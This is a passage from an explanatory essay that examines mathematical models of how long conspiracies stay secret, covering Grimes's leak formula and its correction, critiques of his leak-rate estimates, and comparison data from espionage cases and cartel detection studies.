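In a footnote to *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), a Dutch blog post about the paper, Kloptdatwel gives the correct exponent and points out that very large groups would leak even sooner than Grimes claimed. The error therefore doesn't make any of the theories he rejects more plausible. It also makes little difference to his leak rates, because the expected number of leaks per year was well below 1 in all three of his cases. But the ceiling it put on the hazard does explain why five of the seven times he reports fall between 3.15 and 3.70 years, although the groups range from about 400,000 people to more than 700,000.

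In 2021 Grimes applied the model to conspiracy theories about COVID-19. He used the same formula but with a leak rate per week instead of per year, which moved the ceiling to one leak per week. For the claim that telecoms companies were hiding a link between the virus and 5G, he counted 2.1 million insiders and found a 95 percent chance of exposure after 20 weeks. With the yearly version, the same number of equally discreet insiders would have taken three years to reach that chance. The basic model gives about 18 weeks with either unit.

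### The correction of March 2016

Grimes made a more visible mistake in modeling secrets whose insiders die or disappear. He took the formula for a constant number of insiders and replaced $N$ with the number still alive at time $t$. In one example, 5,000 people with a leak rate of 5 in a million share a secret, and their number halves every ten years. His graph showed the chance of exposure climbing to 12 percent after 14 years and then falling.

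The chance that something has already happened cannot fall as time passes. Three days after publication, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, compared the graph to a medical study in which dead patients come back to life. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, explained that when 2,500 insiders are left after ten years, the formula gives the chance of a leak as if there had only ever been 2,500. It leaves out the chance that one of the other 2,500 leaked the secret before dying.

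In *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), published that March, he added up the hazard year by year instead:

$$L = 1 - e^{-\int_0^t [1-(1-p)^{N(s)}]\,ds}$$

For all but very large groups, the correction amounts to multiplying the leak rate by all the person-years so far, including those of insiders who have since died. In the example, the chance of exposure after 50 years is 4 percent under the original formula and 29 percent under the corrected one. The corrected curve rises ever more slowly towards 30 percent and never turns down. The correction left the ceiling on the hazard in place, and the formula still had it in 2021.

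Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, replied to nmrqip that its conclusions stood because they rested on a constant number of insiders and the error had only understated the risk. Robbins answered that they stood only because Grimes had never tested the model over periods long enough for deaths to matter, and that what remained was a standard probability curve. Both were right, since the mistake makes no difference for the Moon landings but affects the part of the model needed to study secrets that last a lifetime.

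### Insiders who die, and insiders who are replaced

If a secret concerns a single past event, nobody new has to learn it. Grimes's main example of this kind has 5,000 insiders with an average age of 40, who die according to a standard mortality curve and have about 34 years left on average. With a leak rate of 5 in a million, the corrected formula gives a total risk of about 56 percent by the time the last insider dies. The original formula gave a peak of 38 percent after 29 years.

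Such a group has only a limited number of person-years, so its secret has a real chance of never coming out. In the basic model with a constant $N$, the survival probability falls towards zero, so the secret always comes out eventually.

The original paper said that the risk of a leak exceeds 5 percent at around 650 participants, a figure meant to cover all time. The corrected figure, 1,328, is higher only because it covers just ten years. Over the insiders' whole lives, the corrected formula allows fewer than 400 participants before the risk exceeds 5 percent.

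A secret can also get out after an insider dies. Robbins points out that people leave behind papers that others find in attics. He asks, too, why an insider's leak rate should stay the same for decades when some secrets matter less as the years pass.

Grimes doubts that conspirators could shorten the process by killing one another, because the survivors would panic. He supposes that each survivor's leak rate rises as fast as the number of survivors falls, so killing half the group would make each survivor twice as likely to talk and leave the overall hazard unchanged.

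When a secret needs constant upkeep, staff turnover keeps adding insiders. Suppose an organisation has 100 posts whose holders know the secret, and ten of them leave and are replaced each year. After 20 years there are 300 living insiders, if nobody has died, and together they have kept the secret for 4,000 person-years. Counting only the staff in post each year would give 2,000. If each insider has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, the secret has a 67 percent chance of surviving the 20 years, rather than the 82 percent implied by the lower count.

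In his COVID-19 paper, Grimes also modelled a faster version of this growth. He assumed that every team publishing research on the virus would have to join a conspiracy run by public health bodies, and fitted a curve to the growing number of publications. With this change, the time to an even chance of exposure fell from 171 weeks to 50.

### Why an old secret is safer than a new one

The basic model assumes one leak rate for every secret, but the rates in Grimes's cases differ by a factor of 60. If leak rates vary between secrets, those with the highest rates tend to come out early, and the secrets that remain disproportionately have discreet insiders.

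To see how strong this effect is, suppose that leak rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. It has a shape $a$ and a second parameter $b$, measured here in person-years, and the average leak rate is $a/b$. A secret with leak rate $p$ survives $M$ person-years with probability $e^{-pM}$. Averaging this over all the possible leak rates gives

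$$S(M) = \int_0^\infty e^{-pM}\,\frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\,p^{a-1}e^{-bp}\,dp = \left(\frac{b}{b+M}\right)^a$$

where $\Gamma(a)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two exponentials combine into $e^{-(b+M)p}$, so the leak rates of the surviving secrets follow another gamma distribution, with $b+M$ in place of $b$. Their average leak rate is therefore $a/(b+M)$, which falls as the person-years accumulate.

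Suppose each secret has 100 insiders, the shape is 1, and the average leak rate is 1 in 10,000 per person-year, so $b$ is 10,000 person-years.

| Age of the secret | Average leak rate among survivors | Chance of lasting another 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 50 years | 1 in 15,000 | 75% |
| 100 years | 1 in 20,000 | 80% |

If every secret had a leak rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a secret of any age would have a 61 percent chance of lasting another 50 years. If the rate varies between secrets, a new secret has an even chance of lasting 100 years, a 50-year-old one another 150, and a 100-year-old one another 200.

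This resembles Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something non-perishable has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, gives a strict definition in which the expected remaining life is proportional to the present age. The gamma model adds a constant, so even a brand-new secret has an expected life above zero.

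No insider in this calculation becomes more discreet over time. Demographers have known since the 1970s that a mixed population can seem to grow hardier simply because its frailest members die first. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes this in discussing a similar puzzle about how AI systems fail at long tasks. Observing many cases once each cannot show whether the individual hazards are falling or the cases merely differ. Researchers can test this for AI systems by running the same task repeatedly, but they cannot do the same for a secret because it can come out only once.

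How much safer a secret becomes with age also depends on how discretion varies among insiders. In the example, all the insiders of a given secret are equally discreet, perhaps because they share a profession or a cause, so each person's silence is evidence about the others. If discretion instead varied independently from person to person, 50 quiet years would reduce the average leak rate only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,050, however large the group, because each person's silence would be evidence only about that person.

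Even when leak rates vary, doubling the number of insiders halves the time to an even chance of exposure, as long as the newcomers are like the existing insiders. This is because the group accumulates person-years twice as fast.

### When insiders influence one another

The assumption of independence is the hardest to defend, because people who share a secret usually know one another and care what the others will do. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this dependence in British hospitals. In the model, someone reports wrongdoing, each colleague forms a private impression of how serious it is, and they all decide at the same time whether to back the report. Managers then accept or reject it, depending partly on how many colleagues backed it.

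A colleague in this model gains from backing a report that succeeds and suffers for backing one that fails, so each is readier to speak if the others will. In equilibrium, all of them use the same cutoff and speak only if the wrongdoing seems more serious than that:

$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{B}\left[k + \phi H + \frac{s^*}{1-s^*}\,\Delta\right]$$

Here $B$ measures the credit for backing a report that proves right, $k$ is the trouble of speaking up, and $\phi H$ is the harm to colleagues whose own conduct would come under scrutiny if they testified. $\Delta$ is what a colleague gains by staying silent when the report fails, and $s^*$ is the share of colleagues who must support the report before the managers accept it. The weight on $\Delta$ rises from one when half must support the report to four when 80 percent must, because each colleague thinks it less likely that enough others will join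 in.

Ercole assumes that the number of colleagues is large, but the number does not appear in this formula. Every additional insider adds to the hazard in the basic model, whereas in Ercole's the cutoff is the same for a hundred colleagues as for a thousand. If their impressions of the wrongdoing are accurate, nearly all of them speak or nearly all stay silent. When enough of them are implicated, nobody speaks, even if they all privately believe the report.

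That silence can also deter the original whistleblower. Suppose she gains 3 units if she is believed, loses 5 to punishment if her report is rejected, and loses 1 by reporting in either case. She gains overall only if her chance of being believed is above 75 percent. Legal protection from punishment would lower that threshold, but Ercole shows that it doesn't change the colleagues' cutoff, so it can produce more reports without getting any more of them accepted.

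The model supports the general claim that insiders' choices depend on one another, but it applies less directly to leaks to the public. Ercole's whistleblower needs managers to accept her report, and they look at whether her colleagues support it. Someone who takes convincing documents to a newspaper may not need a colleague's support.

One insider's disclosure can also make the next easier, as MI5 and SIS feared Masterman's book would. The clearest printed disclosures of Ultra before Winterbotham's book all came between 1967 and 1973, after more than twenty years with few like them. If the insiders had acted independently, the disclosures would have been spread more evenly, though the opening of the archives and the insiders' age could also explain the cluster.

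An event that affects all the insiders, such as a change of government or a scandal, may also lead several to talk at the same time. Suppose such an event comes once every 50 years on average, that each insider then has a 5 percent chance of talking, and that nobody talks otherwise. A secret with 200 insiders lasts 50 years on average, because somebody is almost certain to talk at the first event. Reducing the number of insiders to 100 adds only about four months, but reducing it from ten to five raises the average from 125 years to 221.

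Grimes's formula happens to be exactly right for a world like this if crises come once a year on average and $p$ is each insider's chance of talking in each crisis. The hazard then cannot exceed one per year, however many insiders there are, because they talk only during crises.

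## Can a leak rate be estimated from secrets that have come out?

Grimes estimated the leak rate in his formula from three American scandals because it cannot be derived mathematically. Critics have objected to nearly every step. Some also doubt the older belief he was trying to quantify, that a large secret cannot last because somebody always talks.

### "Someone would have talked"

The philosopher Brian Keeley defended a version of this belief in *Of conspiracy theories* (1999). One of his cases was the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Some people suspect that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms were involved. Keeley found it impossible to believe that none of the bureau's staff in the city would have revealed this out of guilt or self-interest, if only to a lover or a relative. He thought modern bureaucracies contain too many people with too many different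 aims to keep a highly damaging secret for long. But he saw no way to tell good conspiracy theories from bad ones before looking at the evidence.

*Can You Keep a Secret?* describes three versions of what Ross calls the argument from loose lips, which is that someone in a large conspiracy would talk. Keeley argues that anyone who knows how many ways a large secret can come out has reason to doubt that a large group could keep one. A bolder version holds that any large conspiracy would have come out by now. Grimes estimates the probability of a leak from a group of a given size. Ross points out that the bolder version has to hold even for people who would lose their money, reputation and freedom by talking. Nobody who relies on that version cites a study of how such people behave.

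*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) disputes Keeley's premise that large secrets usually get out. Hagen argues that nobody knows what agents tell their lovers, and that a secret told to a lover may go no further. Keeley wrote that government agencies are "plagued with leaks and rumors", but Hagen presumes that intelligence agencies run covert operations continuously and that the public hears of few of them. Hagen can't count the successful operations either, so neither he nor Keeley is well placed to say whether large secrets usually hold.

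Hagen builds on two objections by the philosopher David Coady. The first is that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, so the fraction of secrets that come out is unknown. The second is that a secret can serve its purpose before it comes out, as the Manhattan Project's secrecy from the American public did. Hagen grants that the second objection doesn't help defend a decades-old conspiracy theory, because such a theory requires the secret to have been kept until now.

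### Counting everyone in the building

Dentith objects in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that a conspiracy can look big even if only a few of the people involved know its full extent. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as insiders to PRISM, but Robbins thinks the number could have been hundreds or even tens. If 300 people knew, Grimes's method gives a leak rate of about 4 in 10,000, which is 100 times the figure he used.

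Grimes deliberately overcounted the people who knew each secret, which made his leak rate too low. He counted whole institutions again when he applied that rate to conspiracy theories, which makes exposure look more likely. If the same share of staff knew the secret in both cases, the two errors cancel. For example, a leak rate 100 times too low and a headcount 100 times too high give the right risk of exposure, but the shares aren't guaranteed to match.

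The estimate for a Moon landing hoax depends heavily on how many people are counted as insiders. Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred people, rather than 411,000, could have revealed it. At Grimes's rate, a hoax known to 300 people would have had only about a 6 percent chance of exposure between 1969 and 2016. But this calculation corrects NASA's headcount but not the NSA's. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the estimated leak rate per person is higher, and the chance of exposure by 2016 rises above 99 percent.

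Grimes counted whole scientific fields because he thought that anyone working with the data would notice a fraud. But that would be discovery by outsiders, which his model leaves out. Hagen imagines that a group of scientists at the drug company Merck finds a cure for cancer and the managers suppress it. He asks why everyone at Merck would have to know, let alone the staff of the seven other companies on Grimes's list. He also cites Ted Goertzel's observation that Soviet astronomers tracked the flight to the Moon. The Soviet Union had every reason to expose a hoax, so its silence is better evidence against one than the number of people who worked for NASA.

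### Who spoke, and who listened

None of the people who exposed the three scandals Grimes studied was a conspirator. Whitehurst reported fraud that he had taken no part in, Snowden discovered the surveillance and objected to it, and Buxtun was a worried public official. Dentith concludes that the cases do not capture what Grimes wants to measure. Hagen thinks this goes too far, since all three worked inside the institutions concerned and Grimes could fairly call them insiders.

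Dentith's distinction still matters for the leak rate, because the keepers of a secret can choose whom they recruit but not who stumbles on it. Grimes's cases may measure how often a bystander with a conscience finds something out, and a small group of willing participants could have a much lower rate.

Grimes also assumes that any leak will expose a secret, which was not true even in his own cases. According to Hagen, Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. A group of Black professionals, including Bill Jenkins of the Public Health Service, sent an editorial denouncing the study to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened. In 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information, but few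 people paid much attention until Snowden produced documents.

Hagen argues that false confessions are common, so the public has good reason to doubt a true one that comes without proof. He lists several people who made incriminating remarks about the assassination of President Kennedy, including a CIA officer who was apparently drunk at the time, but he does not offer these remarks as evidence that the CIA was involved.

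The leak rate counts only leaks that attract attention, so insiders could gossip a great deal and still have a low one. This weakens Robbins's joking objection that if people were as discreet as Grimes's figure implies, the dictionary would have no word for gossip.

### The study that was in the journals

Tuskegee is an odd case for measuring secrecy, because its doctors published their results in medical journals. They deceived the patients, but the 6,700 officers whom Grimes counted were not hiding the study from their own profession. The case mostly measures how long it took for somebody to object loudly enough. Hagen adds that the published articles made the study impossible to deny once people looked.

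Hagen also disputes the start date. Grimes counted from 1947 because he thought the study became unethical only when penicillin was available. Hagen replies that the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, and that the ethics are irrelevant because the question is how long people kept the secret. Counting from 1932 gives 40 years and 268,000 person-years, which lowers the leak rate from 4.2 to 2.6 in a million.

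That is below the PRISM rate, and Grimes's rule was to use the lowest rate he found. At the new rate, about 1,970 people could share a secret for ten years before the risk of a leak passed 5 percent, up from 1,257.

Hagen thinks the 40 years of secrecy refute Grimes outright, because if several thousand people could keep one secret that long, no valid analysis could justify dismissing a theory about a smaller or younger conspiracy. This is too strong, since one precedent shows that such secrecy is possible but not how often it happens. The precedent is also consistent with Grimes's formula, which at his own leak rate gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. Hagen's objection works better against Grimes's summary, that conspiracies of 1,000 people quickly become untenable.

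### Three cases and nothing left to test

Grimes assumed that each secret had reached at least an even chance of exposure when it came out, but if the hazard is constant, one secret in ten comes out before its chance has reached 10 percent. If PRISM were one of those, its leak rate would have been about 0.6 in a million, a seventh of Grimes's figure.

A larger sample would average out such accidents, but Robbins complains that Grimes extrapolated from only three cases. All were American and involved large institutions, and two came from law enforcement or the security services, where secrecy is part of the job. None involved a group of ten or 20 people. Robbins would have preferred to collect many secrets held by groups of different sizes and plot how long each lasted.

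In the discussion that nmrqip started on the journal's website, Robbins compared the paper to a law that all objects fall to the ground within two seconds, tested only with drops of up to a metre. He was criticising the paper's faulty treatment of insiders' deaths, but the criticism also applies to the leak rate, because Grimes used all three cases to set the rate and had none left to test its predictions.

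The economist Richard Tol argued in the same discussion that the paper's only contribution was its data, since the mathematics was textbook material, and that three observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor, replied that three estimates were better than none, and that Grimes had used the lowest and discussed the limitations. Bauch's defence is fair for a first attempt, but the highest of the three rates is 60 times the lowest, so a fourth case could easily fall outside the range.

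### The secrets missing from the sample

Secrets that are still intact cause a worse problem than a small sample does. Suppose 1,000 secrets begin in the same year, each with 100 insiders. Twenty years later, a researcher estimates the leak rate twice, first from the exposed secrets alone and then from all 1,000.

| True leak rate | Secrets exposed in 20 years | Estimate from exposed secrets alone | Estimate from all 1,000 |
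|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 181 | 1 in 970 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The true rate falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the estimate from exposed secrets hardly changes. Secrets that come out within 20 years do so after about ten years on average, so with 100 insiders the estimate is about one leak per 1,000 person-years. This estimate depends mostly on how long the researcher has tracked the secrets.

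Grimes argues that his inflated headcounts more than make up for this, and they might. If he overcounted insiders by a factor of 100, the two errors would cancel only if the true leak rate were 1 in 100,000. His estimate would be ten times too low if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and ten times too high if it were 1 in a million. So nobody can tell whether the headcounts make up for the error without already knowing roughly what the leak rate is.

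Ross adds that secrets that have not come out may differ in kind from those that have. Their keepers may punish talkers more harshly or choose recruits more carefully, which could be why the secrets have survived. A large collection of exposed secrets would then be no more representative than three. People at the top of a conspiracy can also threaten those below them, so insiders' silences are not independent of one another, although the formula requires them to be.

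Ross argues that an experiment would not help either. Researchers would need participants who were inclined to lie and felt little guilt about it. They would also have to threaten these participants with consequences as severe as those of exposing a real conspiracy, which no ethics board would approve. Ross concludes that there is no feasible way to estimate the leak rate for large secrets that nobody has exposed.

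Grimes may overestimate how readily secrets leak in general, because some end without a leak. When a government opens its files on schedule, historians can add up the person-years of people who never talked, but Grimes's sample omits them. Ultra partly fits this pattern, since British officials had agreed to an official history before they let Winterbotham publish.

### What Ultra implies

Ultra is also a useful test, because Grimes did not use it to set his leak rates. The table compares headcounts of 1,000 and 10,000. The larger figure treats everyone associated with Bletchley as an insider who lived until 1974.

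| Insiders | Person-years | Chance of surviving at Grimes's low rate | At his high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290,000 | 31% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 29,000 | 89% | 0.2% |

With either headcount, the rate from the FBI laboratory is far too high for Bletchley's staff. The low rate is consistent with Ultra's survival, but so are many other rates. Ultra would have had at least a 5 percent chance of surviving at any rate up to about 10 in a million with 10,000 insiders, or up to about 100 in a million with 1,000.

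If Winterbotham's book is counted as the only leak that reached the public, the rate is 3.4 in a million for 10,000 insiders, close to Grimes's figure. The match means little, because the rate depends on the headcount and would be 34 in a million with 1,000 insiders. Censorship also reduced the number of leaks, since McLachlan wrote about Ultra in 1968 and had to take it out. Bertrand published in 1973, but few people noticed. If both count as leaks, the rate at which insiders tried to tell the public is about three times as high.

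Ultra is also a selected case, though the selection works in the opposite direction from Grimes's. People study Ultra's secrecy because it lasted so long, so a leak rate drawn from Ultra alone is probably too low for codebreaking secrets as a group.

### What Los Alamos implies

Los Alamos gives a rough rate for leaks to a rival. If the laboratory had 2,000 insiders, roughly its whole staff, for the 2.3 years from its opening in spring 1943 to Hiroshima, that is 4,600 person-years. Four insiders (Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer) are now known to have spied for the Soviet Union, which is one spy for every 1,150 person-years.

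The true rate was probably higher, since the staff grew over time and most residents did not know the goal. If there were 500 insiders on average, the rate would be one spy per 290 person-years. But Fuchs was already spying when he arrived, so his case was a failure of vetting rather than a change of heart on the job. Without him, the rate for 2,000 insiders is about one spy per 1,500 person-years.

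The leak rate estimated from publicly known Los Alamos spies has doubled since 1950, when the public knew of two. It knew of three by the end of 1995 and four by the end of 2019. The cases missing from this estimate are undetected leaks rather than intact secrets, so they make it too low.

| Secret | Kept from | Assumed person-years | Known leaks | Leaks per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
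| Ultra, 1945–74 | Public | 10,000 people × 29 years | 1 | 3.4 |
| Ultra in wartime | Soviet Union | 5,000 people × 5 years | 1 | 40 |
| Los Alamos, 1943–45 | Soviet Union | 2,000 people × 2.3 years | 4 | 870 |
| Los Alamos, 1943–45 | Public | 2,000 people × 2.3 years | 0 | Below about 650 |

The wartime figure for Ultra assumes an average of 5,000 insiders over five years and counts only Cairncross as a leaker. The last row counts no leaks because Raper seems to have written his column from local gossip, and no insider at Los Alamos is known to have told the public about the bomb before Hiroshima. At a rate of 650 leaks per million person-years, the chance of no leak in 4,600 person-years would have been about 5 percent, so higher rates are unlikely.

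Los Alamos alone is weak evidence that insiders leak more readily to a rival than to the public. If each of the four leakers had been equally likely to choose either audience, the chance of all four choosing the Soviet Union would have been 1 in 16. Ultra supports the same conclusion, since its leak rate to the Soviet Union was about 12 times its later rate to the public, but each rate is based on only one leak.

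Grimes did not intend his leak rates for espionage, and the low one fits it very poorly. At that rate, 4.09 in a million per person per year, the chance of four or more spies in 4,600 person-years is about 5 in a billion, compared with about 3 percent at his high rate.

There are good reasons for espionage to be more common than disclosure to the press. A spy can hope to keep his job and his freedom, while someone who goes to the press usually loses at least one of them. A newspaper may ignore a tip it can't verify, but a foreign intelligence service has a strong reason to follow it up. Moscow could also check Hall's report against Fuchs's. A rival can also steer its agents into secret work, as when Cairncross's controller encouraged him to seek a post in codebreaking or SIS. The Los Alamos rate partly measures how hard Moscow was trying, so a secret that no rival was looking for would presumably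 leak at a lower rate.

### What silence can rule out

Even with a reliable leak rate, silence would be only one piece of evidence. Suppose that, under the model, a real conspiracy would have had a 95 percent chance of coming out by now, and nothing has come out. The remaining 5 percent is the probability of silence if the conspiracy theory is true, not the probability that the theory is true, as Ross reads it. Silence divides the odds in the theory's favour by 20, whatever they were beforehand. A theory that started at even odds would fall to a probability of about 5 percent, and one that started at one in a million would fall to about one in 20 million.

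Ross's main point does not depend on this slip. Strong evidence can outweigh a factor of 20, just as seeing her numbers drawn on television can convince a person she has won the lottery, against much longer odds. He thinks anyone who wants to reject the theories has to address the evidence their believers cite, though he does not defend the theories himself.

The absence of a leak is weakest as evidence against small conspiracies. Ross calculates that at Grimes's low rate, 100 conspirators would have only a 4 percent chance of exposure after a century, and would take about 7,327 years to reach 95 percent. The argument that someone would have talked therefore can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else.

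Keeley's answer is that each investigation that finds nothing forces believers to suppose that the investigators were in on the plot, so he expects small conspiracies to grow into large ones. Ross replies that conspirators could mislead the investigators instead of recruiting them, though this works only for some secrets. Ross estimates that faking climate change would take about 75,000 scientists even if only half of those who publish on it were involved, but a handful of officials who ignored a warning would need no other accomplices.

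Ross's figures for 100 people rely on the same leak rate that he says nobody can estimate. At the FBI laboratory's rate, a group that size would have a 91 percent chance of exposure within a century, instead of 4 percent. If its members spied for a rival as often as the Los Alamos staff did, the first spy would appear after about 11 years on average.

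## What do espionage cases, cartels and other long secrets add?

The leak rates from Ultra, Los Alamos and Grimes's three scandals each depend on what a handful of people did. Larger collections of cases exist for espionage and price-fixing. American security researchers have compiled a file of publicly known spies going back to 1947, and economists have studied hundreds of cartels.

### How often cleared Americans spied

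The US Defense Department founded a personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986, after learning that Navy radioman John Walker had been betraying cipher secrets for 20 years. The centre keeps a database of Americans known to have spied. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analysed all 209 people then in it. Most had passed defence secrets to a foreign government or tried to, but some had leaked to the press, broken export controls or stolen trade secrets.

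By her figures, 138 of the 209 held a security clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. Calculating a rate from the 138 requires knowing how many Americans held clearances, and for most of the period nobody counted. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) cites official estimates of about 4.2 million in 1983 and 3.2 million in 1993. The first official tally, for 2010, was just under 4.3 million. According to Security Magazine (2012), it left out cleared people who were not using their access, and the corrected total was 4.7 million. The number reached 5.1 million in 2013 and had fallen to about 4.2 million by October 2019, according to the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence.

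An average of about 4 million is therefore reasonable for the years since 1980 and a guess for the years before.

| When the spying began | Known spies with a clearance | Assumed person-years | Known spies per million person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–79 | 51 | 132 million | 0.4 |
| 1980–89 | 50 | 40 million | 1.3 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 104 million | 0.4 |
| All years | 138 | 276 million | 0.5 |

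The rate for all years is one known spy per 2 million person-years, about an eighth of Grimes's low leak rate. The 1980s stand out because many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets. Most did it poorly, and the authorities stopped 39 percent of that decade's spies before they passed anything on.

### Why the true rate must be higher

The count covers only spies who were caught and publicly named. Herbig has no doubt that there are others, some known only to the authorities and more still undiscovered. Her centre's list grew from 117 people in 1992 to 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008, and several of the 36 added after that had started spying long before. Marta Velazquez, a government lawyer, began working for Cuba in 1983. The FBI learned about her in 2002 from Ana Montes, a friend she had recruited, who had become the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. Prosecutors indicted Velazquez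 in 2004 but did not unseal the charges until 2013.

The denominator is also too large, because not everyone with a clearance sees secrets. In 2019, about 1.3 million of the 4.2 million cleared people had no current access to classified information. Leaving them out would raise that year's rate by 44 percent, and many of the rest presumably saw little that a foreign government would want. The counts may also be unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, checked about 300 statistics on the clearance system from 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete, though many of the errors concerned how long vetting took.

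The known rate is only a lower bound. If the public knows of one cleared spy in ten, the true rate is about 5 per million person-years, close to Grimes's low figure. But if cleared Americans in general had spied as often as the Los Alamos staff did, about 240,000 of them would have been spies, which is very hard to believe. Moscow's special effort at Los Alamos probably explains much of the higher rate there.

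But the rate measures how often a cleared person betrays anything at all, and a spy seldom knows or hands over everything. The chance that an insider betrays one particular secret is therefore lower, unless it is the only valuable secret he has.

### What the spies were like

Of the 207 spies whose route into espionage is known, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited, 30 of them by relatives or friends. Watching for foreign recruiters would therefore have missed more than half of the spies, as it missed Fuchs and Hall. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began before 1980. Money was the most common motive, although more than half of those whose payments are known received nothing, in many cases because the authorities stopped them first. Since 1990 money has become less common as a motive, and divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause,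 have become more common.

People without clearances also mattered. Of the 62 who had none, 21 worked with an accomplice who did. Kendall Myers, an analyst at the State Department, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years without pay. He memorised documents or took notes, she transcribed them, and she sometimes passed papers on by swapping shopping carts with a Cuban agent in a supermarket. Randy Jeffries was a messenger at a Washington firm that transcribed secret congressional testimony. He was supposed to tear up old pages, but in 1985 he took some to the Soviets. Neither he nor Gwendolyn Myers would have appeared on any official list of insiders.

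Of the 209 spies, 56 spied for five years or more. That share fell from 37 percent of those who began before 1980 to 18 percent of those who began after 1989, which Herbig finds heartening. But part of the fall must be an illusion, because the database stopped in 2015. It could not include someone who started in 2012 and will not be caught until 2030, so the most recent group is bound to be short of long careers.

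### How often price-fixers get caught

A cartel is a secret agreement among competing firms, usually to keep prices up. Cartels differ from state secrets in that a few managers at each firm may be enough to run one, those managers have a strong financial motive to keep quiet, and authorities are actively looking for cartels.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, made the first estimate of how often American cartels are caught. They used 184 convictions from 1961 to 1988 and a "birth and death" model, in which cartels form at random and all end at the same constant hazard, $\lambda$. As in the basic leak model, the average life is then $1/\lambda$ years, and short-lived cartels are much more common than long-lived ones. They chose the $\lambda$ that made the observed durations most probable. An average of six years, for example, gives a $\lambda$ of one sixth, or about a 15 percent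 chance of ending within a year. Bryant and Eckard concluded that the yearly chance of being caught was at most 13 to 17 percent.

Combe and colleagues applied the same model to 86 convictions by the European Commission between 1969 and 2007 and estimated the probability of detection at about 13 percent. In *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (2019), García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín estimated it at 10.7 percent for cartels caught there from 2011 to 2018.

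These studies are often quoted as showing that 13 to 17 percent of cartels get caught each year. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, explain why this is a mistake, one that Harrington admits to having made himself. A cartel can also end because a member cheats or the market changes, and nobody may ever hear of it. The durations show how often cartels end for any reason. If $k$ is the yearly chance of collapse and $q$ the yearly chance of discovery, the data reveal only the chance of avoiding both:

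$$s = (1-k)(1-q)$$

If discovery is just as likely in the year a cartel collapses as in any other, the share of cartels that nobody ever discovers is $1 - q/(1-s)$. The table shows three ways in which 15 percent of cartels could end each year.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Yearly chance of collapse | Share never discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 93% |

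In all three cases, the cartels that come to light last 6.7 years on average. Economists can estimate how long cartels last, but they can't tell from those durations which row is true or how many cartels escape detection.

Harrington and Wei also asked whether convicted cartels are typical of cartels in general. Unstable cartels tend to collapse before anyone discovers them, so convicted cartels look longer-lived than the average cartel. Cartels that are easy to detect end early and are over-represented among convictions, which has the opposite effect. The two biases partly offset each other, and after correcting for them, Harrington and Wei estimate that a cartel has a 17 percent chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both.

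### Counting firms like fish

Ecologists can estimate the size of a population without counting every animal. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a later catch of 50 includes ten marked fish, about a fifth of the lake's fish are marked, so the lake holds about 500.

Ormosi, in *A tip of the iceberg?*, treated price-fixing firms in the same way. The European Commission "marks" a firm by convicting it, the firm goes back to its market, and some are later caught in another cartel. Ormosi recorded the years in which the Commission caught each of 588 firms between 1985 and 2009. Firms enter and leave cartels all the time, so he needed a version of the method that allows the population to change. It can't be used to estimate how many guilty firms there are, but it does estimate the chance of being caught, using the firms that were caught more than once. His estimates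 of that chance were mostly between 10 and 20 percent a year.

Ormosi's method has problems of its own, which weaken its apparent confirmation of the earlier figures. A firm convicted only once may have reformed, gone out of business or become better at hiding. A convicted firm may also attract more attention than one with a clean record. García-Verdugo and colleagues treat Ormosi's result, like the others, as an upper limit. They also report an objection by Park and colleagues that the method does not allow firms to stop colluding for a while and then start again. Park and colleagues used a different statistical model on American data for 1970 to 2009 and estimated a yearly chance of detection and punishment of between 9 and 23 percent.

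The damage done by undetected cartels is even harder to estimate. Davies and Ormosi estimate that it is at least twice the damage done by detected cartels, and they call this a cautious figure.

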